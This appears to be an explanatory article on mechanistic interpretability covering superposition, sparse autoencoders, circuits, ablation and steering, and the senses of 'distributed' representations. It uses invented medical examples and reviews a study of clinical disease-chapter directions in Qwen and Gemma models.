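# Distributed circuits behind concept representations in language models

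## Features, circuits and the meanings of "distributed"

A language model is a neural network that computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside the network between the text and the prediction. A text about kidneys activates one group of the model's internal units, and texts about fractures or heart attacks activate others. The parts of the model that together activate such a group form a circuit, and researchers tend to call the result "distributed" when many parts contribute to it. The word predates language models and has at least four meanings, depending on whether it refers to many neurons, features, copies or causes.

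### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. A transformer cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers whose length runs from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, and each block adds a vector of its own to the one that came in. The vector that accumulates at a token in this way is the token's residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it as a running sum:

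r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where r(i) is the residual stream after layer i, a(i) is the output of that layer's attention block, m(i) is the output of its MLP, and r(0) is the vector the token started with.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out a property of this sum that much of circuit research relies on. Every block takes its input from the stream by a linear operation, so what it reads from the sum equals the sum of what it would read from each term. In an invented model with two numbers per token, the starting vector for "kidney" is (0.6, 0.1), an attention block adds (0.1, 0.2) and an MLP adds (0.3, −0.3), which makes (1.0, 0.0). A later unit that reads the first number receives 1.0, of which 0.6 came from the word itself, 0.1 from attention and 0.3 from the MLP. Real models also rescale the vector before each block reads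 it, but for a given text that step can be treated as multiplying every term by the same factor, so the proportions stay the same.

An attention block consists of several attention heads, each of which independently adds its result to the residual stream. Heads move information between tokens. In "The surgeon removed the kidney because it had failed", the starting vector for "it" holds nothing about organs. A head can match "it" with "kidney", take part of the residual stream at "kidney" and add it to the stream at "it". One set of weights determines which token the head draws on, and a separate set determines what it carries over. In text-generating models, a head can draw only on the current token and earlier ones. Everything that influences a unit is therefore upstream of it, meaning earlier in the computation and at the same token or an earlier one.

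An MLP works on one token at a time. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give its standard form as

m = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where h is the residual stream that the MLP receives, W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and σ is a non-linear function that acts on each number separately. The simplest such function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each number that comes out of σ is the activation of one neuron. A neuron thus has one direction along which it reads (its row of W₁) and one along which it writes (its column of W₂). Many newer models multiply two readings together, and their neurons can be active with a positive or a negative sign.

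Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 239,616 neurons in its MLPs, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues therefore calculate that, by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the number of neurons that have written to the stream is a hundred times its number of dimensions.

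### Neurons, features and superposition

Many neurons in such a model are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. As a result, the most direct way to read the model, listing what each neuron responds to, often fails. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds strongly to both the names of Japanese cities and the names of genes. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a polysemantic neuron must be highly active for two distinct concepts, and changing its activation must alter the model's behaviour on both.

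How polysemantic a neuron looks depends on which of its activations one inspects. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested how well one can tell neurons apart by the texts that activate them. On their strongest activations, neurons scored about as well as the learned units that researchers use in their place. Across the whole range of activations, the neurons' scores dropped noticeably, while those of the learned units dropped less.

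A feature is a direction or learned unit inside a model that becomes active for a recognisable kind of input. A direction is a fixed set of proportions among the numbers of a vector, and it may involve a single neuron or thousands. Projecting the model's activations onto a feature's direction measures how strongly the feature is present. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is a hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues regard as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

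If features are directions, a model can store more of them than it has dimensions by letting the directions overlap. This is called superposition, and it could explain polysemantic neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied it in tiny networks trained to compress a list of features x into a shorter vector h = Wx and then recover the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). W holds one direction per feature, Wᵀ reads along those same directions, and b is a constant.

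Let there be three features, "kidney", "fracture" and "heart attack", and only two dimensions. Placed 120 degrees apart, their directions are

- kidney: (1, 0)
- fracture: (−0.5, 0.87)
- heart attack: (−0.5, −0.87)

Multiplying any two of these vectors entry by entry and adding the products gives −0.5, so a feature at strength 1 interferes with each of the others by changing its reading by −0.5. With b at zero, the possible cases are as follows.

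| Features present, each at strength 1 | Stored vector | Readings before ReLU (kidney, fracture, heart attack) | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Kidney and fracture | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, it is recovered perfectly because ReLU removes the negative interference. When two are active, each is recovered at half strength, and when three are active, they cancel and the output is zero.

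Whether the arrangement is worthwhile therefore depends on how often features occur together. If each of the three features occurs independently in one text in a hundred, only about 1% of the texts that contain any of them contain two or more. If each occurs in half of all texts, the share is 57%. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks stored extra features in superposition when features were rarely active, but kept only as many features as they had dimensions when features were constantly active. For three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, which gives each feature two thirds of a dimension by their measure. The measure divides a feature's squared length by the sum of all features' squared overlaps with its direction, including its own, which here gives 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25).

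Rotating the triangle by 30 degrees also produces a polysemantic unit. The directions for kidney and fracture become (0.87, 0.5) and (−0.87, 0.5), so someone who recorded only the second coordinate would see a "neuron" that responds equally to kidneys and fractures.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for real language models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over from their toy networks. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and co-authors in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough neurons for every feature. A neuron that responds to two unrelated things is therefore compatible with superposition but does not establish it.

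### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations to recover features from them. It takes an activation vector x, computes a much longer list of feature activations z, most of them zero, and rebuilds x from that list:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The encoder E, the decoder D and the constants b and c are all learned, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training minimises ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total activity in z, with λ setting the strength of the penalty.

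The triangle shows why the second term is needed. Its three directions add up to zero, so the vector (1, 0) has more than one exact reconstruction. One has kidney at 1 and the rest at 0, and another has kidney at 1.2 with fracture and heart attack at 0.2 each. Total activity is 1 in the first and 1.6 in the second, so the penalty favours the first, which uses only the kidney feature. After training, researchers collect the texts on which each feature is most active and give the feature a label.

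The reconstruction is never perfect. When kidney and fracture occur together, an encoder that reads along the three directions outputs 0.5 for both concepts, and the decoder returns (0.25, 0.43), half of the true vector. As is common in this research, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* inserts the SAE into the running model and adds the error back as a separate term, so that the model's output stays the same. The error term has no label, and its contribution remains unexplained.

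An SAE's features also depend on how it was trained. Barez and colleagues write that the known failures of SAEs include features that never become active, duplicate features, and features that change when the SAE is retrained from a different random start. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky and Nanda, 2024) describes a related tool, the transcoder, which uses a wider, sparsely active layer to imitate the step from an MLP's input to its output.

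### Circuits, ablation and steering

A model's whole computation can be drawn as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads, neurons or features, and an arrow leads from each node to those it influences. The same unit at two tokens counts as two nodes. A circuit is a sparse subgraph (a small set of these nodes and arrows) that accounts for a particular behaviour. Some circuits describe an ability across a collection of texts, while others describe what the model does with one text, since the relevant nodes and arrows can change with the input.

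There are two basic tests of whether the selected parts matter causally. One is ablation, in which the experimenter removes a component or sets it to a neutral value and observes what changes. The neutral value can be the component's average over many texts, or it can be zero, which is simple but may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

Arora and colleagues used ablation to evaluate circuits for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. After "The parents", the model should score "are" higher than "is". They set everything outside the candidate circuit to its average value and measured how much of that preference remained, using the preference with the whole graph ablated as the baseline. To take invented numbers, if the intact model prefers "are" by 4 points, the fully ablated model by 0 and the circuit alone by 3.6, the circuit preserves 90%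 of the effect. They also did the reverse, ablating only the circuit, which should remove almost all of the preference if the circuit is complete. A circuit of about 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both tests.

That finding contrasts with earlier comparisons, which had favoured SAE features over neurons. Arora and colleagues attribute part of the difference to earlier work measuring the MLP's output, where W₂ has already mixed the neurons. Measuring the neurons before that mixing made the circuits about a hundred times smaller, and a better method of scoring each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap. Subject–verb agreement is a simple grammatical task, though, and medical concepts may well behave differently.

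To steer a model, an experimenter adds a feature's direction to the activations, or subtracts it, and observes how the model's behaviour changes. In one task in the same paper, the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. The researchers found small sets of neurons that carried the intermediate step from city to state, and they changed the answer by steering these neurons.

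Ablating a learned feature and steering with it are the same operation with different settings. For transcoders, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) changes the feature's activation, which turns the list of activations z into z′, and adds D(z′ − z) to the MLP's output. Setting the activation to zero ablates the feature, and raising it steers the model. Adding only the difference leaves the reconstruction error unchanged.

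Superposition complicates both tests. Suppose the triangle's fracture feature is active at strength 1 and someone steers by adding twice the kidney direction. The stored vector moves from (−0.5, 0.87) to (1.5, 0.87). The kidney reading rises to 1.5, as intended, but the fracture reading falls from 1 to 0 as a side effect. Real models have far more dimensions and much smaller overlaps between most pairs of features, but a strong push along one direction can still change the readings of overlapping features.

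Negative results also need careful interpretation. If ablating a component changes nothing, the component may not have contributed to the behaviour, or another may have compensated for its loss. A successful steering experiment shows that a direction can change the behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on that direction, or on that one alone. Barez and colleagues note that although researchers can steer a model towards or away from refusing a request along a single direction, refusal may have other representations that nobody has identified.

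### From Hinton's patterns to Olah's distinction

The term "distributed representation" goes back to research on neural networks in the 1980s. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrasted distributed representations with local ones, which give each entity its own unit. In a distributed representation, each entity corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many entities. Later writers have sometimes kept only one of these two conditions.

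The main benefit that Hinton and colleagues claimed was generalisation. Each unit stands for a small property, which they called a microfeature, and similar things share many microfeatures. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it changes the connections of the units active for chimpanzees. Many of these units are also active for gorillas, so the network's predictions about gorillas change too, without any further mechanism. If it then learns that other apes dislike onions, it corrects the connections of the shared units, so that only the units that distinguish chimpanzees from other apes encode the fact. Hinton's companion paper of the same year, *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, examined how such patterns can represent concepts, and Barez and colleagues credit it with showing that a network can learn these patterns by itself.

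Hinton and colleagues also argued that units responding to broad, overlapping zones of a space can together locate a point more precisely than narrow units can, provided that few points need representing at once. In a space with k dimensions, their accuracy is proportional to n·r^(k−1), where n is the number of units and r is the radius of the zones. In six dimensions, doubling the radius improves accuracy by a factor of 2⁵ = 32. If many points are close together, however, each zone contains several of them and the pattern of active units no longer separates them. The triangle fails for a similar reason when all three features occur together.

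By 1991 people used "distributed" so loosely that the philosopher Tim van Gelder sorted out its meanings. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* reports three of them: a representation may use many units per item, consist of broadly tuned and overlapping units, or store several items in the same units. Van Gelder preferred the third and noted that it comes in degrees.

Interpretability researchers now use a distinction from *Distributed Representations*, an informal note by Olah (2023). He separates composition, in which several independent features combine to represent one thing, from superposition, in which many features share too few neurons. His examples are coloured shapes, but organs and disorders work just as well. Four organs (kidney, heart, lung, liver) and four disorders (infection, tumour, infarct, injury) make 16 combinations.

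With four organs and four disorders, a local code needs 16 neurons, one for each combination. A compositional code needs eight, one for each organ and one for each disorder, so "kidney infarct" activates one organ neuron and one disorder neuron. A dense code needs only four, since four on-or-off neurons have 2⁴ = 16 patterns, and this is the maximum degree of superposition. The compositional and dense codes both look distributed compared with the local one, but they behave very differently from each other.

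In the compositional code, whatever a later layer learns about kidneys applies to all kidney disorders at once. This is not true of the dense code, because in general no weighted sum of its four neurons picks out "kidney". However, the compositional code has limitations too. No choice of weights lets a later neuron respond to kidney infarct and heart tumour but not to kidney tumour or heart infarct. The weights for the first two disorders have the same total as those for the other two (kidney + infarct + heart + tumour), so the first two cannot both lie above a threshold while the other two both lie below it. A text that mentions a kidney infarct and a heart tumour would also activate the same four neurons as one that mentions a kidney tumour and a heart infarct. Hinton and colleagues had described both difficulties as the binding problem, and neither occurs in the local code.

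Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same capacity. In his simplified example, ten on-or-off neurons can form 1,024 patterns. They can represent ten features that combine freely, or up to 1,024 items of which only one occurs at a time. Mixtures of the two strategies are possible when features are rare, because combinations that hardly ever occur leave room for others. On this argument, a representation with many active units does not necessarily have the advantages of both strategies. Olah presents the argument as an informal note that may have missed earlier work.

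A classifier can detect a concept even when the model has no feature for it. In Olah's local code, for example, a simple classifier can detect "kidney" by adding up the four kidney neurons, although the code has no kidney feature, only features for kidney infection, kidney tumour and so on.

### Four senses of "distributed"

Hinton and colleagues mainly asked how units represent things. Circuit researchers also ask what produces a representation, and when they ablate part of a model, it matters whether a second copy exists. Four senses of "distributed" need to be kept separate. The medical examples below are invented, and each is designed so that only one sense applies.

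**One feature may be spread over many neurons.** For example, the direction for "kidney" might have a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 neurons that respond only to that word. This is a single feature with one cause and no second copy. No neuron suffices on its own, and removing one lowers the reading only from 1 to 0.99. LibreTexts associates this resistance to damage with representations that use many units per item.

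A feature's spread across neurons is meaningful only inside an MLP, where neurons are distinct units. Rotating the axes of the residual stream and adjusting all the weights to match would give a model that behaves identically, so the number of coordinates a direction involves there is arbitrary. Olah sets this case aside as trivial.

Even inside MLPs, many features are not spread widely over neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the features of 13 open transcoders with the neurons of the layers they imitate. They call a feature a neuron feature if its input and output directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). In the late layers of Gemma models, neuron features made up 5.9% of all features in the model with 1 billion parameters and 37.1% in the one with 27 billion, but they accounted for 57.9%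 and 82.8% of feature activations. They were rare in early layers. One therefore has to check whether a given medical feature is spread over neurons.

**One concept may be composed of several features.** Suppose one neuron responds to "cardiac" and another to "infarct", and together they represent a heart attack. Each feature occupies one neuron, has no copies, and is activated only by its own word. In "renal infarct", the "infarct" neuron is still active, but a kidney neuron replaces the "cardiac" one. Ablating the "infarct" neuron removes the disorder from the concept but leaves the heart, whereas ablating one neuron of a feature spread across many would only weaken that feature. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give a similar example, in which a "Michael Jordan" feature and a "sport" feature combine into one for talk about basketball.

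**One feature may exist in redundant copies.** Suppose two neurons each respond to "fracture" and write the same vector at strength 1, and a later unit is active whenever it reads more than 0.5 along that vector. Ablating either neuron leaves the later unit active, and ablating both switches it off. Each neuron carries the whole feature, whereas if the feature were spread across them, each would carry only part of it. An experimenter who ablates one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Barez and colleagues name a related difficulty, the hydra effect, in which other components compensate for one that an experimenter has removed.

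An interpretability tool can contain duplicates that the model doesn't. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in one large transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, a single matched neuron in the model typically had two transcoder features, usually one for each sign of its activation, with an occasional second copy.

**One feature may have many upstream causes.** Suppose a single neuron represents "heart attack" and receives 0.4 from a feature for chest pain, 0.3 from one for pain in the left arm, 0.2 from one for sweating and 0.2 from one for shortness of breath, with a constant of −0.6. Its activation is 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.5. Without the sweating feature it falls to 0.3, and without the chest-pain feature to 0.1. The representation of a heart attack is still completely local, because it consists of one neuron and has no copy elsewhere.

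Several of these senses can apply at once in a real model. For example, the heart-attack neuron could write to a direction that other neurons share, and a later layer could hold a second copy. But each sense can also occur alone, so evidence for one does not establish the others. In particular, showing that a representation has many causes does not by itself show that the representation is distributed.

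The same applies to a concept cluster, a group of activations or features that respond to related content, such as the disorders of one organ. Which upstream parts jointly produce the cluster, and in which of these senses is the result distributed?

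## What counts as a cluster of related activations

Researchers have to decide what belongs to a concept cluster before they can trace what produces it. They have worked with three kinds of object: activation vectors that lie close together, features with a common theme, and a single direction that stands for the concept. The words "chest" and "kidney" show how these differ. "Chest" means a part of the body in a hospital discharge note, but a piece of furniture in "chest of drawers". "Kidney" means an organ in both a discharge note and a recipe for steak and kidney pie, but only the note is about medicine.

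### Vectors that lie close together

Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, defined a concept as a cluster of activation vectors. Their method, ConceptX, took about 250,000 word occurrences from news text (25,000 words in ten contexts each) and recorded the vector of each occurrence in every layer of seven models, namely BERT, an early transformer, and its relatives. Every occurrence started as its own cluster. The method then repeatedly merged the two clusters A and B with the lowest cost, until 1,000 clusters remained in each layer:

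cost = n(A) · n(B) / (n(A) + n(B)) × ‖mean(A) − mean(B)‖²

where n is the number of occurrences in a cluster. In an invented example, let the first of two numbers record the word "chest" and the second any reference to the body.

| Layer | "Chest" in a note | "Chest" of drawers | "Lung" in a note | Cost of merging the two chests | Cost of merging the note's "chest" with "lung" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
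| Early | (1, 0.2) | (1, 0) | (0, 0.2) | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Later | (0.3, 1) | (0.3, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.045 |

In the early layer, the method groups "chest" the piece of furniture with "chest" the body part because they are the same word. In the later layer, it groups the body part with "lung".

The real clusters changed with depth in a similar way. Word fragments and suffixes dominated the lower layers, while clusters in the higher layers better matched categories that depend on context, such as parts of speech. Some clusters were anatomical, including one in BERT of words for parts of the face. Depending on the model, between 43.6% and 72.4% of clusters matched one of the human-defined categories that Sajjad and colleagues tried, and many of the rest mixed several categories.

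Each occurrence can belong to only one cluster, which works better for "chest" than for "kidney", because the kidney in the recipe is both an organ and an ingredient.

Closeness can also be a poor guide to meaning. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) compared vectors for the same word used in two senses in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, but the SAE features computed from them differed much more. A large component common to both vectors could produce this result. For example, (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although they share only their first number.

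### Features with a common theme

A cluster can instead be a set of features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) examined SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and looked for features whose directions had a high cosine similarity. These neighbouring features usually had related meanings. For instance, features for other places in San Francisco lay near a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. In attribution graphs, researchers group related features by hand and call the groups supernodes.

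A text can activate many features at once, so we no longer have to choose between grouping the two uses of "kidney" together and separating them. The recipe can activate a kidney feature and a food feature, while the discharge note can activate the same kidney feature and a clinical feature. Ideally, the two meanings of "chest" would activate different features.

Minegishi and colleagues tested whether SAE features distinguish the meanings of a word. They used 1,112 pairs of sentences that shared a word, half with the same meaning and half with different meanings. One pair used "space" for outer space and for a gap between teeth. The researchers checked whether the most active SAE feature at the word was the same in both sentences. Accuracy rose with the number of features in the SAE but levelled off at about 49,152, which is 64 times the width of the residual stream. The SAEs became better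 at separating different meanings from about layer 6 of 12. Because an SAE with random activations would separate different meanings perfectly, the researchers also scored whether words with the same meaning activated the same feature. They acknowledge that the most active feature may have nothing to do with the word's meaning.

Researchers usually rely on automatic labels to decide which features share a theme, and these labels can mislead. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features, includes a transcoder feature in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B labelled "medical context". It is active on 18.3% of tokens in a general collection of text, far more than medical writing could plausibly account for, and "Patient" is the output token whose score it lowers most. Another feature, in layer 7 of GPT-2 small, is labelled "mentions of medical specialties" and is active on only 0.041% of tokens, but the tokens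 whose scores it raises most are fragments such as "roit" and "ropolis". These scores measure only a feature's direct effect on the output, and a layer-7 feature may act mainly through later layers. Even so, a label derived from the texts that activate a feature is weak evidence of what the feature does.

### Splitting and absorption

Which features belong to a cluster also depends on the size of the dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest, a pattern called feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a simple case in Gemma 2 2B, where one feature responded to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another to those starting with a capital "L". To detect splits, they trained classifiers on one feature, then two,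 and so on, and counted a split when an extra feature clearly improved classification.

A small dictionary might have one kidney feature, while a larger one might have separate features for kidney disease, kidney transplants and kidneys in cooking. The cluster would grow from one feature to three even though the model had not changed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a split may reflect structure in the model, but may also just improve the SAE's score in training. A dictionary with fewer features than the model may instead merge features that often occur together, which the literature calls hedging.

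Absorption causes more trouble, because a feature stops responding to some of the texts that its label covers. Suppose a model represents "organ" along (1, 0) and "kidney" along (0, 1). Kidneys are organs, so a text about kidneys has the vector (1, 1). An SAE could represent it with two features at strength 1, for a total activity of 2. Or its kidney feature could have the direction (0.71, 0.71), which already includes "organ", and activate alone at 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but the sparsity penalty favours the second because its total activity is lower. The encoder then uses the direction (1, −1) for the organ feature, so the feature responds at strength 1 to a text about another organ, at (1, 0), and at 0 to the text about kidneys.

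Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data. They generated vectors from four features at right angles to each other and trained a four-feature SAE on them. When the original features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside a more common one, the SAE's version of the common feature did not activate if the rarer one was present. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cautions that the proof compares only one simple family of dictionaries and does not show that the best possible dictionary absorbs.

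The same thing happened in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One SAE feature responded to most tokens beginning with "s" but not to "short", which activated a feature for that word instead. The "short" feature's direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with "starts with S" as the main feature's, but it was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of the information. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

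Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. The average rate reached about 0.35 and rose with the SAE's size and sparsity, so training a larger SAE does not solve the problem. They think their measure underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where the main feature does not activate at all and one other feature clearly activates in its place.

Because of absorption, a text about kidneys could be missing from the cluster for organs even though the model represents the kidney as an organ. Someone who traced the causes of the "organ" feature would then miss everything that produces this representation in texts about kidneys.

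*Tree SAE* (2026) describes a related fault, composition, in which an SAE learns one feature for "red triangle" instead of separate features for the colour and the shape. In medicine, a single "kidney infarct" feature could hide that the model represents organ and disorder separately.

*Glyph* (2026) reports a similar problem with features learned from clinical images, reports and laboratory results. SAEs that keep only the K strongest features tended to learn fine-grained features and miss broader concepts in the clinical hierarchy. *Glyph* proposes a Matryoshka loss, which averages the reconstruction errors from using only the first m features, for several values of m. The earliest features must then reconstruct the data without the others, so training pushes them to represent broad concepts.

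### One direction for a concept

A concept direction is usually the mean activation on texts with the concept minus the mean on texts without it. Projecting a new text's activation onto this direction gives a score, so whether the text belongs to the cluster depends on the threshold for that score. It also depends on which texts without the concept were used to compute the direction.

Suppose three numbers represent kidneys, clinical language and food. A kidney patient's note is (1, 1, 0), a heart patient's note is (0, 1, 0) and the pie recipe is (1, 0, 1). Subtracting the heart patient's note from the kidney patient's note gives the direction (1, 0, 0), on which the recipe scores as high as the kidney patient's note. Subtracting everyday prose at (0, 0, 0) instead gives the direction (1, 1, 0). Scaled to length 1, this direction gives the kidney patient's note a score of 1.41 and the other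 two texts 0.71, so it separates the kidney patient's note from the recipe but rates the recipe and the heart patient's note as equally close to the concept. For some concepts, a single direction may not be enough.

In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) built concept directions for 17 groups of diseases in 11 open models, five from Qwen and six from Gemma. They used 8,617 discharge notes from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified hospital records. Medical coders had assigned each note diagnosis codes from ICD-9, a standard classification of diseases, and the researchers grouped the notes by the ICD-9 chapter of their main code. Most chapters follow organ systems, such as the circulatory or digestive system, but some, such as infections and tumours, span several systems. The researchers used half of the notes to build the directions and choose settings,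 and the other half to test them.

For a chapter C, the direction in a given layer is

v(C) = W · (mean of z inside C − mean of z outside C)

where z is the list of SAE feature activations for a note, computed from the average of the activation vectors of all its tokens, and W is the SAE's decoder. Suppose features for kidneys, infection and hospital language have average activations of 0.9, 0.4 and 1.0 in kidney notes and 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 in all other notes. The direction is then 0.8 times the kidney feature's direction plus 0.1 times the infection feature's. Hospital language cancels out.

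Because the decoder is linear, v(C) equals the average reconstruction inside the chapter minus the average outside it. So two dictionaries that produce the same reconstructions give the same direction, even if one splits or absorbs features that the other keeps whole. Real dictionaries make different reconstruction errors, so their directions can differ. When the researchers trained a new SAE on II-Medical-8B, a medical model in the Qwen family, its chapter directions were close to those from the original dictionary, with an average cosine similarity of 0.84.

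The published list of chapters contains errors. From the seventh chapter on, each name is printed next to the code range of the following chapter, so "sense organs" has the ICD-9 range for circulatory diseases. The note counts add up to 9,217, not 8,617. The list also has no chapter for injuries, although the authors write elsewhere that fractures belong to one. If they grouped the notes by the printed ranges, heart attacks would count as diseases of the sense organs and fractures as ill-defined conditions. The directions would still separate real groups of diseases, but the groups would have the wrong names.

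### What the chapter features respond to

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how well a feature identifies a chapter by its AUC, the probability that a random note from the chapter scores higher than a random note from outside it. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. At the best layer, the best single feature reached an AUC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. A linear probe, which is a classifier trained on the whole activation vector, reached 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the eleven models. The researchers treat the probe's AUC as the ceiling for any linear method. One feature is therefore often nearly as informative as the whole vector, though less so in the weaker Gemma models. The notes include the section in which doctors state the diagnosis, so some of these features may simply detect the written diagnosis.

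The researchers next took the ten best features for each chapter and counted how many were active on other kinds of text. The averages for the Qwen models were as follows.

| Text | Active features out of ten |
|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis, such as "acute myocardial infarction" | 2.0–2.7 |
| Chapter title | 1.3–2.9 |
| Notes from a neighbouring chapter | 0.3–0.6 |
| Sentences about geography, sport and food | 0–0.016 |

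The paper concludes that the features respond to a patient's clinical story and not only to disease names. The drop for bare diagnoses may be partly due to their length, since they contain only a few tokens, but length cannot explain the result for neighbouring chapters. The paper does not report testing ambiguous words, so we don't know whether the features would respond to "kidney" in a recipe.

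The researchers assume that full notes from the right chapter activate all ten features, because they selected the features using such notes, but a high AUC does not guarantee this. A feature active on every note of its chapter and on only 6% of other notes would have an AUC of at least 0.94, higher than the best features achieved. So either the features miss some notes from their own chapter, or they are active more often in distant chapters than in neighbouring ones.

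The directions also worked on questions written by patients, though less well than on discharge notes. Without refitting, they reached AUCs of 0.630 to 0.815 in the Qwen models. The paper reports the share of above-chance performance that remains. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 0.792 on discharge notes and 0.630 on patient questions, so its share is (0.630 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5), or 45%. The highest share was 86%, for Qwen3.5-27B.

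### Steering towards the right chapter

In the main steering experiment, a model read a discharge note and chose the letter of the matching chapter from a list of 17. Vaidyanathan and colleagues scaled the right chapter's direction to length 1, multiplied it by a strength of up to 100 and added it to the residual stream at the last token before the answer. They tried every layer, used half of the notes to pick the best combination of layer and strength, and used the other half to measure the change in the right letter's probability. They had to know the right chapter to add its direction, so the gains measure the direction's influence and not an improvement in unaided diagnosis.

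| Model | Layer | Probability before steering | Change | 95% interval | Change minus that from random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 23 | 0.376 | +0.0685 | 0.0652 to 0.0719 | +0.044 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 19 | 0.465 | +0.0515 | 0.0475 to 0.0555 | +0.033 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 32 | 0.422 | +0.0692 | 0.0645 to 0.0739 | +0.094 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 54 | 0.581 | +0.0406 | 0.0364 to 0.0447 | +0.057 |
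| II-Medical-8B | 24 | 0.111 | +0.0780 | 0.0695 to 0.0867 | +0.064 |
| Gemma-3-4B-pt | 8 | 0.099 | +0.0058 | 0.0053 to 0.0062 | +0.041 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 8 | 0.443 | +0.0154 | 0.0115 to 0.0194 | +0.011 |
| MedGemma-4B-it | 6 | 0.483 | +0.0057 | 0.0030 to 0.0084 | −0.003 |
| Gemma-3-27B-pt | 5 | 0.321 | +0.0015 | −0.0005 to 0.0036 | +0.033 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 2 | 0.553 | +0.0014 | −0.0005 to 0.0036 | 0.000 |
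| MedGemma-27B-text-it | 11 | 0.496 | +0.0193 | 0.0154 to 0.0231 | +0.025 |

The effect is clear in the Qwen models and small in the Gemma models, where two of the six intervals include zero. In MedGemma-4B-it, random directions did slightly better than the chapter's own directions. The paper suggests that the SAE may be the cause, because it came from MedGemma's general-purpose parent model.

The last column can overstate the effect of steering. In Gemma-3-4B-pt, steering raised the right letter's probability by only 0.0058, while random directions of the same length lowered it by 0.035. Most of the 0.041 difference comes from the drop caused by the random directions.

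Random directions were one of four controls. Another tested whether the chapter direction merely pushes the model towards a letter. Every output token has a direction in the final layer that raises its probability, and the chapter direction might have been similar to the one for the right letter. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.003, and adding the letter's direction at the same layer and strength did not reproduce the effect. A third control added the direction of a wrong chapter. The fourth shuffled the chapter labels before building the directions, to check whether meaningless groups would also produce useful directions. The paper describes the third and fourth controls but gives no figures for them in the letter task.

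In a second experiment, which also tested wrong chapters, three models wrote their own diagnoses for 1,624 notes while the researchers added a direction at every generated token. Adding the right chapter's direction produced between 1.1 and 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred notes. Random directions did not help, and directions for wrong chapters made the diagnoses worse. The effects were modest. Steering changed between 74 and 136 answers per model, and the result for the one Gemma model was not significant by itself (p = 0.08).

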